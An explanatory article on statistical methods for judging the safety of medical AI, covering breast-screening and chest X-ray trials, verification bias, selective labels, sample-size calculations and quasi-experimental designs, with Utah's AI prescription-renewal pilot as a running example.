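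### A trial that waited for late harm

The researchers who ran MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, planned from the start to look for late harm. Their AI gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The hospital's imaging system assigned women at random just after their mammograms, so follow-up began at the same point in both groups and their case mix differed only by chance. Women stayed in their assigned group for the analysis even when the AI failed to produce a score.

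The obvious danger was that a single radiologist would miss a cancer that a second would have caught. Nobody would know at the time, and the cancer might appear as a lump a year later. Cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, are called interval cancers. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers chose the rate of interval cancers as the trial's main outcome, although it meant waiting at least two years after the last woman joined.

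The researchers running the mammography screening trial reported results before all the outcomes were known. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, report a safety check planned for when 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 expected with two radiologists. The rate was 6.1, so they continued. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then published detection results for all the women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard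 double*, just over three years after enrolment ended.

| Result | Women analysed | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety check: cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 80,020 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Full trial: cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 105,915 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Full trial: interval cancers, per 1,000 | 105,915 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning the researchers set out to show that the AI was not worse than standard care by more than a fixed margin. They would accept at most 20% more interval cancers, having weighed this against the radiologists' workload, which AI cut by 44%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard care, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention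 Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes.

The AI passed narrowly, and only because its group happened to have fewer interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If both groups had had 88, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the AI would have failed. Lång and colleagues had calculated that 100,000 women would give the trial at least an 80% chance of success. But with interval cancers this rare, the trial would probably have failed if the AI had been exactly as good as two radiologists.

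Follow-up also changed the interpretation of the detection results. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group later had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have become dangerous.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. This result is closely linked to the number of interval cancers, so it isn't stronger evidence than that number, though it may seem to be. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity by itself. If the AI group had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

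The overall ratio also cannot rule out extra missed cancers among the low-risk examinations that only one radiologist read, because better detection among the high-risk examinations could have offset them. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the result does not apply to an AI that clears routine cases without a radiologist.

### What no harm in 250 cases can prove

Few AI services have 100,000 cases, and many will start with a short record and no known harm. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

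p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula for series of more than 30 patients to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications.

After 250 cases without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. If doctors cause harm in 0.5% of similar cases, the AI could cause harm more than twice as often and still have this record. An AI with a harm rate of 1.0% would have no harmful cases in 250 about 8% of the time.

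*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a service has no recorded harm in 250 prescriptions for each of nine groups of medicines, the limit for all 2,250 together is 0.13%, but for blood thinners alone it is still 1.2%. The rule also assumes that cases are independent. If the 250 prescriptions went to only 100 patients, and harm depends mostly on the patient, the limit is closer to 3%.

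It also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who find no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients and for how long. In the earlier example, following 250 patients for 30 days would provide no information about the harm from missed blood tests.

The limit does not estimate the AI's actual harm rate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare two treatments. An AI with 250 clean cases has a limit of 1.2%, while a group of doctors with 2,500 clean cases has a limit of 0.12%, entirely because the doctors have ten times as many cases.

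### How many cases does a comparison need?

Comparing two harm rates takes far more cases than a clean record of 250. With p₁ and p₂ as the true rates, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. For rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, the formula gives about 4,700 cases per group, with about 24 harms expected in one group and 47 in the other. Smaller differences require many more cases. Telling 0.5% from 0.7% takes about 23,400 per group, and telling 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 86,000.

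These figures assume random assignment. A matched or weighted comparison usually has to start with more cases.

Doctors' cases are often easier to collect than the AI's, and including more of them reduces the number of AI cases needed, up to a point. With four doctor-handled cases for each AI case, evaluators could distinguish an AI rate of 1.0% from a human rate of 0.5% with about 3,500 AI cases instead of 4,700. Even with unlimited doctor-handled cases, they would need about 3,100 AI cases.

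Drug safety researchers have combined these approaches. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the upper limit on the rate of liver problems at 0.24% if none occurred. But the researchers expected some liver problems whatever the drug did, so they added a control group of similar size from the same period and a larger one from another period.

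The number of cases needed also depends on the outcome window. In the example with missed blood tests, detecting the AI's extra harm would take about 23,000 patients per group with a 180-day window. It would take 43,000 with a 360-day window and 82,000 with a 720-day window, because more harm from other causes occurs in a longer window, which makes the same difference harder to detect. A 90-day window would require about 177,000, since only a quarter of the extra harm has appeared by then.

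## What if errors are looked for only in some cases?

Harm can take months to appear, so many services also judge an AI by asking doctors to review its decisions. Doctors review every case the AI hands over, because someone has to decide it, but they often review few of the cases it approves. They therefore notice its unnecessary handovers but don't see most of its misses. This is verification bias, the error that arises when people check decisions more in some kinds of case than in others.

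### Misses among the approved requests

Suppose an AI receives 10,000 prescription renewal requests, approves 7,000 and hands the other 3,000 over to a person. Doctors review all the handovers and find that 2,000 needed a person, meaning that a careful doctor would not simply have renewed the prescription. They also review a random 700 of the approved requests and find that 14 needed a person.

| AI's decision | Requests | Reviewed | Needed a person, among those reviewed | Needed a person, estimate for all |
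|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 7,000 | 700 | 14 | 140 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,700 | 2,014 | 2,140 |

Among the reviewed requests, the AI caught 2,000 of the 2,014 that needed a person, or 99.3%. But doctors reviewed only one approval in ten, so each of the 14 misses represents about ten. Across all requests, the AI therefore caught about 2,000 of 2,140, or 93.5%, and its true miss rate is more than nine times the uncorrected one. If doctors had reviewed no approvals, they would have found no misses, and the AI would have appeared to catch every request that needed a person.

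The correction makes the result less certain. With 14 misses in 700 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the share of approvals that needed a person is about 1.2% to 3.3%, so the AI may have caught anywhere from 90% to 96% of the cases that needed a person.

The same bias makes the AI look too cautious. Among the reviewed requests that did not need a person, it approved only 686 of 1,686, or 41%. The corrected figure is 6,860 of 7,860, or 87%. A company that relied on the raw counts might loosen its system unnecessarily. In Utah, doctors called 31% of the AI's handovers too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doctors there were still reviewing every decision, so they could see both kinds of error. Once they only sample the approvals, the raw counts will make loosening the system look more justified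 than it is.

### Weighting the reviewed cases

Inverse-probability weighting, which evaluators use to balance two pathways, also corrects verification bias. Each reviewed case counts 1/π times, where π is the probability that it would be reviewed. A handover that was certain to be reviewed counts once, and an approval that had a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times.

The probability of review can differ between kinds of case, provided the evaluators know it. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 approvals are for blood thinners, and doctors review half of these but only 200 of the other 6,000. They find 40 misses among the blood thinners and two among the rest. Each blood thinner miss counts as 2 and each of the others as 30, so the estimated total is 80 + 60 = 140. Multiplying all 42 misses by ten, the overall ratio of approvals to reviews, would wrongly give 420. This audit measures misses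 much more precisely for the riskier drugs than for the others, where finding one more miss would add 30 to the estimate.

In 1983 the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published an equivalent correction. Write H for handed over, A for approved and N for a request that needed a person. The share of such requests that the AI caught is then

P(H | N) = P(H) × P(N | H) / [P(H) × P(N | H) + P(A) × P(N | A)]

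In the example this is 0.3 × 0.667 divided by (0.3 × 0.667 + 0.7 × 0.02), again 93.5%. Evaluators can also apply the formula separately to each drug or age group and then combine the results.

Both methods assume that, among cases with the same AI decision and the same recorded features, the chance of a review does not depend on whether the AI was wrong. Choosing cases at random guarantees this. If complaints prompt the reviews instead, weighting the reviewed cases would overstate the AI's error rate, because patients are more likely to complain about bad decisions. If busy reviewers skip the longest files, weighting would probably understate the error rate. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of case that nobody reviews.

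In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest a random audit for AI that reports X-rays without a radiologist. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause. According to Fortune (2026), Oskowitz has described a similar plan for Utah, where a random 10% of an AI's work would be checked once full review ends.

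A 10% sample measures common mistakes well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. There would be about an 80% chance that the month's 100 reviews included neither. Even after a year, with about 24 dangerous renewals, there would be an 8% chance that the doctors had not seen any.

### Outcomes that never happen

A reviewer can often find a missed blood test in the patient's file, but some facts cannot be recovered because the decision prevented them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced it in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, defines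 it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives loans and hiring as further examples, since a bank cannot see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The problem arises with prescription renewals when evaluators test an AI on past requests that doctors decided. Suppose the AI would approve 1,000 of them. Doctors approved 900, and nine of those patients (1%) came to harm. The doctors refused the other 100, perhaps because a patient sounded confused on the telephone. No one knows how many of those 100 patients a renewal would have harmed, and leaving them out probably makes the AI look safer than it is.

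Weighting the issued renewals to resemble the refused ones would work under two conditions. The recorded features must account for the doctors' choices, and patients of every kind must sometimes have received the renewal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to get a single estimate, and points out that a judge may have information missing from the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition rarely holds, because the people whom every human decision-maker would turn down never appear in the outcome data.

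Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to return to court. The lenient judge releases 900. The evaluator asks the algorithm to pick the 200 riskiest of those 900 and treats them as jailed, which leaves 700 defendants whose outcomes are all on record. If 63 of them failed to return, the algorithm combined with the lenient judge did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

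Contraction works only if defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had safer defendants. It also never tests the algorithm on the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. If the algorithm would have released some of them, its own record could be worse. A clinic that gives each request to the next free doctor could use the method, but not to test an AI that approves more renewals than the clinic's most lenient doctor, even though such an AI's approvals most need testing.

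Bounds on the harm rate require weaker assumptions. Renewals might have harmed anywhere from none to all of the 100 patients whom the doctors refused, so the AI's harm rate on the 1,000 requests lies between 0.9% and 10.9%, which is too wide a range to be useful. If evaluators assume that the refused patients faced between one and five times the risk of the others, the range narrows to between 1.0% and 1.4%. The upper bound depends on the assumed maximum of five times the risk, so evaluators should show how it changes if the true multiple is ten (1.9%).

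### When the reviewers are wrong

A random audit can still mislead if the reviewers make mistakes, because the weights multiply their errors too. Suppose five of the 14 misses in the example involved facts that the AI never asked about, and the reviewers read only its conversation with the patient. They would find nine misses, and the AI would seem to catch 95.7% of the requests that needed a person. If they instead found all 14 but also wrongly counted 1% of the sound approvals as misses, they would report about 21 misses and the figure would be 90.5%.

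In Utah the first kind of error is the greater danger, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming their own may also be swayed by it. To measure this, a service could hide the answer from a random half of its reviewers and compare how often the two halves agree with the AI.

It also matters who employs the reviewers. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the company gave the state its own analyses of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, these analyses used a published framework for rating medical risk, and no reported case ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". A published framework makes the ratings easier for outsiders to check, but the company still chose the rating for each case. The ratings also covered only disagreements,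 so if both the AI and the doctor overlooked a patient's failing kidneys, the renewal went to the pharmacy without a risk rating.

### Second opinions on disagreements alone

Some evaluations, including the one in Utah, use a second reviewer only for cases where the first reviewer disagreed with the system. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this discrepant resolution. Because the second reviewer never sees the cases where the first reviewer and the system agreed, this step can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

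Of every 1,000 renewals that Utah's AI recommended, the first doctors approved 910. Second doctors approved about 60 of the other 90, which raised agreement from 91% to 97%. If the second doctors had tossed a coin for each case, agreement would still have risen to about 95.5%.

Some of those 60 renewals were probably fine. Doctors differ in how much information they want, and a query does not prove that the AI was wrong. But the same differences would have led second doctors to query some of the 910 renewals that the first had approved. If they were exactly as strict as the first doctors, they would have queried 60 of them:

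| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor queries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| First doctor queries | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The top row is hypothetical. With these figures, each doctor approves 91% of the renewals, while 97% are approved by at least one doctor and 85% by both. A company that reports the 97% should also report the 85%, or report only the 91%.

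### How often do doctors agree with each other?

In the same table, the two doctors agree with each other on 880 of the 1,000 renewals, or 88%, and each agrees with the AI on 91%. So the State of Utah's statement that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other may well be true. It would still be weak evidence, because the AI recommended all 1,000 of these renewals. A program that approved every request without reading it would also agree with each doctor 91% of the time.

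Agreement is easy to reach when most cases are routine. Two doctors who each queried 9% of renewals at random would agree on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For the two doctors it is about 0.27, which is low. For the AI and either doctor it is 0, because the AI gave the same answer in every case. To learn whether the AI can tell renewals apart, evaluators have to include the requests it handed over.

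A better study would draw a random sample of all requests and have two doctors decide each one using the patient's full record, without seeing the AI's decision or each other's. Evaluators could then compare how often the doctors agree with each other and how often each agrees with the AI. This would also help them set a pass mark. If doctors agree with each other only 88% of the time, requiring an AI to agree with them 95% of the time would hold it to a higher standard than doctors meet.

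A third doctor could settle the disagreements, and should also see some of the cases where the first two agreed, to catch shared mistakes. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* mentions that panels that meet to reach a consensus can be affected by confirmation bias and vocal leaders, and describes an alternative in which experts discuss each image anonymously online over several rounds.

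A clinic could hide the AI's decision without much extra effort by putting some AI-approved requests into its doctors' ordinary queue unmarked. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random share of the normal X-rays because people who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like. The same cases could serve both purposes.

### AI that clears normal chest X-rays

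Researchers have tested AI on routine chest X-rays more thoroughly than on prescriptions. The AI picks out X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, so that a hospital could report them without a radiologist. In the best of these studies, radiologists who had not seen the AI's results checked every image, including those the AI would have cleared.

*AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists read every X-ray, and a third settled any disagreements. They classified 429 as normal, and the AI cleared 120 of these, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Nine had only minor findings, such as slight wear in the spine, but the tenth showed subtle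 signs of pneumonia, which a CT scan confirmed five hours later.

The hospital's original reports had also called the pneumonia patient's X-ray normal, along with at least four of the other nine X-rays the AI missed. If Plesner and colleagues had used those reports as the standard, they would have counted at least half of the AI's misses as correct.

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) found that the original reports caught 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and the AI caught 99.1%. This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because the AI reached its figure partly by also flagging 72% of the normal X-rays. Radiologists may also have deliberately left trivial findings out of their reports.

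Plesner and colleagues addressed both problems in a second study, with 1,961 patients, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). They counted X-rays as "unremarkable" if they were completely normal or had only minor findings, and they tested the AI at several settings. The percentages for the AI come from *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the counts beside them are calculated from them.

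| Reader | Unremarkable X-rays cleared (of 730) | Remarkable X-rays missed (of 1,231) |
|---|---|---|
| AI at 99.9% sensitivity | 24.5% (179) | 0.1% (1) |
| AI at 99% sensitivity | 47.1% (344) | 1% (12) |
| AI at 98% sensitivity | 52.7% (385) | 2% (25) |
| Original radiology reports | not given | 12.8% (158) |

At all three settings, the AI had fewer critical misses than the original reports. But it had more when Plesner and colleagues set it to miss 158 X-rays, the same number as the reports had missed. A chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing who had made it. Of the AI's 158 misses, 17.1% were critical and 32.3% clinically significant, according to the medical news site HCPLive. Plesner suggested that taking the patient's situation into account makes radiologists' mistakes less serious. An AI that only matched radiologists' overall miss rate would therefore probably do more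 harm than they do.

More recent studies are much larger but check the AI less thoroughly. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran an AI in the background at five NHS hospital sites for a year, without affecting patients' care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologist's report differed, excluding 412 in which software had misread the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI. The paper's miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays, including the four-fifths that the AI did not classify as normal. Among those it did classify as normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

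This was discrepant resolution again, since the experts did not recheck the roughly 11,700 X-rays that both the AI and the radiologist had called normal. If 0.5% of these contained a significant abnormality, the AI's misses would almost triple, from 31 to about 90. But the figure of 31 is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to stop having radiologists read the cleared X-rays, because it counts the patients whose abnormality the radiologist caught and the AI missed. Patients whose abnormality both overlooked would have gone undiagnosed anyway.

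Two other comparisons gave similar results. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports 15 significant misses among 9,821 X-rays that the program ChestLink cleared, or 0.15%. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) found 36 wrongly cleared X-rays, but the auditing radiologists judged none of these errors clinically significant. The AI cleared only about 940 X-rays in all, so by the rule of three its rate of significant misses could have been as high as 0.3%.

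The review by Vasilev and colleagues covers 11 studies, only two of them prospective. It rates three as at high risk of bias, partly because researchers may not have checked every case against the same standard. The larger of the two prospective studies, from Moscow, included 575,549 screening X-rays. The AI cleared 54.8% of them and missed 290 abnormal ones, fewer than one in 1,000 of those it cleared. The review also lists no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays. That is hard to believe, though it may result from rounding, because the reviewers calculated most such counts from published percentages. Several of the reviewers also ran the Moscow study. They conclude that such systems are ready for use, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

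A low error rate among cleared cases can hide poor detection when disease is rare. In an Indian study in the same review, the AI cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays, and 99.9% of those it cleared were normal, but it missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). In a smaller example from *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, 99.7% of the patients whom an AI cleared of a collapsed lung did not have one, but the AI found only three of the four patients who did. Auditors who report the share of approvals that were correct therefore also need to report the share of problem cases that the AI caught.

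British hospitals can still compare an AI with a radiologist on every chest X-ray, because the law requires a person to sign each report. Nash and colleagues warn that this check would disappear if AI reported normal X-rays without a radiologist. A random audit could replace it only in part. Suppose an AI cleared 12,422 X-rays a year, as in the study by Storey and colleagues, and radiologists read a tenth of them. They would expect to find about three significant misses, which is too few to show whether the AI was getting worse.

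## When can random assignment or a natural experiment replace matching?

A random audit shows how often an AI is wrong about the cases it decides, but not how people would have done with the same cases. Matching uses recorded features to estimate this, so a single important missing feature can bias the estimate. If a service randomly assigns eligible cases to the AI or to people, evaluators don't need a complete list of features. Without random assignment, a rota or an arbitrary rule that determines who handles each case can sometimes approximate it.

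### How a lottery balances what nobody recorded

In the earlier example, some patients have daughters who sort their tablets, and no database records this help. If 12% of patients have it and a computer assigns 10,000 eligible requests to the AI or to doctors with equal probability, each group of about 5,000 will include about 600 of these patients. The two shares will differ by chance, but by more than 1.3 percentage points only about one time in twenty. If patients chose between the AI and a doctor themselves, the shares might be 20% and 4%, and collecting more cases would not narrow that gap.

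Random assignment draws both groups from the same pool, so case mix contributes nothing to the raw gap on average, and the gap itself estimates the AI's effect. The confidence interval is also more trustworthy than in a matched comparison because chance is the only source of imbalance. Hidden confounders can bias a matched comparison by any amount, and its confidence interval doesn't account for that error.

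Random assignment should come after eligibility screening and before the AI's assessment. If it comes before screening, the trial needs many more requests. Suppose 60% of requests are eligible, doctors cause harm in 0.5% of eligible requests and 5% of the others, and the AI causes harm in 1.0% of eligible requests. A trial of eligible requests needs about 4,700 per group to detect the difference. With assignment before screening, doctors handle the ineligible requests in both groups, so the overall harm rates are 2.6% in the AI group and 2.3% in the doctor group, and the trial needs almost 42,000 requests per group.

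Randomly assigning patients after the AI has assessed their requests can misstate the AI's effect. If the trial includes only requests that the AI would keep, it leaves out harm from late handovers. Patients in both groups would also have already talked to the AI, whose questions might remind someone to tell the doctor about a fainting spell. Such a trial can still help decide whether a doctor should check the renewals that the AI would issue alone.

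Software should make the random assignment as soon as a request passes the screening, so that nobody can foresee or change it. A receptionist who knows that the next request will go to the AI may hold back a frail patient's request. It is also better to randomize by patient than by request. If the AI handles a patient's request for a blood thinner and a doctor handles her request for blood pressure tablets, the doctor may notice a mistake by the AI and prevent harm that the trial is meant to count.

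### Is it acceptable to assign patients by lot?

Research ethicists generally accept random assignment when experts don't know which option is better, a condition they call equipoise. If doctors have good reason to think an AI is worse for some kind of patient, the eligibility rules should exclude those patients. For everyone else, sending every eligible request to an untested AI exposes more patients to the same uncertainty than a trial would, and produces less evidence.

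A company may object that a trial denies half its patients a faster service. The objection is strongest when patients would otherwise get no renewal at all, as may be true for some of the Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The trial would then have to offer patients assigned to the human pathway a prompt appointment with a doctor, which costs money but leaves both groups better off than before. If a new service can take only 500 patients a month, a lottery is at least as fair as a queue, and the patients who aren't selected provide a comparison group.

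Consent is a harder problem, because some patients will refuse to be assigned at random. The comparison among those who agree is still fair, but its result may not apply to the rest. Evaluators can ask those who refuse for permission to follow their health records, then check whether their risk differs much from that of the patients who agreed.

A service that finds an even split too disruptive can randomly assign a smaller share of eligible cases to people. The next table assumes 2,000 eligible cases a month, a harm rate of 0.5% when people handle them and 1.0% when the AI does, and the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

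| Share left with people | Eligible requests needed | Months | Extra people the AI harms in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,300 | 5 | 23 |
| 20% | 11,700 | 6 | 47 |
| 10% | 19,100 | 10 | 86 |
| 5% | 34,500 | 17 | 164 |

If the AI is dangerous, leaving only 5% of cases with people is much the worst option, though it looks the gentlest. Evaluators take 17 months to detect the danger, and seven times as many extra people are harmed as with an even split. The last row is rough because it rests on only eight or nine expected harms in the human group. If the AI is safer than people, the smaller human share is better for patients, since fewer of them miss out on the AI.

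Nobody knows at the start which is true, so it makes sense to begin with an even split and reduce the human share to about 5% once the results are in. The remaining human share would provide a current but rough comparison if the company updated its software or the state widened the drug list.

### When both pathways assess every case

In a paired design, the AI pathway and the human pathway each assess every case, so their case mix is identical and random assignment is unnecessary. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues used this design in a Spanish breast-screening trial published in *Nature Medicine*. They applied two reading strategies to the routine mammograms of 31,301 women, taken between March 2022 and January 2024. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination independently. In the other, the AI cleared the examinations it classified as low-risk without a radiologist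 reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

| Result | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
| Radiologists' workload | – | – | −63.6% |

The two recall rates come from AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial it covers, like MASAI, tested for non-inferiority, and the AI strategy failed that test on recalls. The AI strategy led to more recalls but also found more cancers, so radiologists recalled about 7.5 women for each cancer found, compared with about 7.6 under the standard strategy.

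The additional cancers detected must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, because clearing an examination can only miss cancers. The higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that the AI cleared examinations safely. In a paired design, evaluators can assess that separately by counting the cancers that double reading found among the examinations the AI had cleared.

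The benefit also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised recalls by 1.3%. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image, the detection and recall rates stayed stable. Workload fell by 62.1% with digital mammography and 65.5% with tomosynthesis.

Pairing makes a trial much more precise because it removes most of the chance differences between two groups of women. If Elías-Cabot and colleagues had split the same women into two groups and found the same rates, the confidence interval for the change in detection would have run from about −12% to +51%. A trial with two separate groups would need about 106,000 women in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

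That precision applies to decisions, not to their consequences. A hospital can't both recall a woman and not recall her, then compare how she fares. If radiologists recall a woman whom the AI cleared and find cancer, evaluators learn that the AI missed it, but her treatment prevents them from seeing how a delay would have affected her. MASAI could compare the cancers that appeared between screening rounds because it assigned each Swedish woman in the trial to one strategy.

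People may also behave differently once the second pathway is gone. A radiologist may worry less about missing something if they know that two colleagues are reading the same examinations, or concentrate harder if they know that researchers are comparing the strategies. In everyday use, nobody would notice a blurred image among those the AI had cleared. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before hospitals adopt such a system.

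A paired trial of prescription renewals would be further complicated because patients, unlike images, can respond differently the second time. A patient who has answered the AI's questions may give a doctor better answers an hour later. Evaluators could randomize whether the AI or the doctor goes first and check whether whoever asks second does better.

### Patients on either side of a cut-off

Some eligibility rules depend on a number, such as an age, a kidney test result or a risk score. Patients just below the cut-off are almost the same as those just above it, but only one group can use the AI. Regression discontinuity compares harm in these two groups. Psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960, in a study of American students who had narrowly won or missed an award.

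Suppose a service scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and sends everyone below 40 to the AI and the rest to people. With people, the harm rate would be 0.2% at a score of zero and rise by 0.02 percentage points with each point of risk. With the AI, it would also start at 0.2% but rise by 0.025 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, the overall harm rate is 0.7% for the AI's patients and 1.6% for people's, so the AI looks less than half as harmful.

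Evaluators would fit one line to the harm rates below 40 and another to those above it, then compare the two lines at 40. The AI's line reaches 1.2% there and the human line 1.0%, so the AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the harm rate. The lines are needed even close to the cut-off, because the AI's patients there are still at slightly lower risk. Directly comparing patients scoring 35–40 with those scoring 40–45 would give a difference of only 0.09 points.

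The method assumes that harm would have changed smoothly across the cut-off if one pathway had handled everyone. This assumption fails if something else changes at the same score, for example if patients above 40 also get a yearly blood test. It also fails if staff adjust the scores. For example, a nurse with a long queue might round a blood pressure down to make a patient eligible. An unusual number of patients just below the cut-off would be a warning sign of this.

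Even a perfectly accurate regression discontinuity estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off. In the example, the AI adds 0.2 points at the cut-off score of 40 but an average of only 0.1 points among the patients it handles, and it would add 0.4 points at a score of 80. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding whether to raise the cut-off from 40 to 45, but much less useful for deciding whether to remove it.

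Comparing patients on either side of a cut-off also requires a very large service when harm is rare. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0% takes about 43,000 patients on each side. If the comparison includes only patients within five points of the cut-off, the service would need more than 850,000 requests, and fitting the lines would increase that number further. Common outcomes, such as a return visit within a month, need far fewer. Utah's pilot selects mainly by whether a drug is on the list, so that rule provides no scale along which to compare patients.

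### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

Chance can also determine who is available when a case arrives. Economists call such chance variation an instrumental variable if it changes which pathway a case takes and affects the outcome in no other way.

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) uses the staff rota as an instrument to compare nurse practitioners with physicians. Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe. In December 2016, the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) allowed its nurse practitioners to work without a physician's supervision. The study covers 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

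The nurse practitioners, like an AI that gets the easier cases, had easier patients than the physicians did. Their patients were younger (60.7 years against 62.5), had fewer long-term illnesses (3.2 against 3.7) and had spent less time in hospital. The nurse practitioners' results also looked better. Adjusting for patients' recorded features reduced this advantage, and using the rota as a natural experiment reversed it.

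| Outcome | Raw averages, nurse practitioners and physicians | Nurse practitioners' effect, adjusted for recorded features | Nurse practitioners' effect, using the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 120 and 175 minutes | About 15% shorter | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $813 and $978 | About 10% lower | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospital admission within 30 days | 0.8% and 1.4% | Lower | 0.25 points higher |

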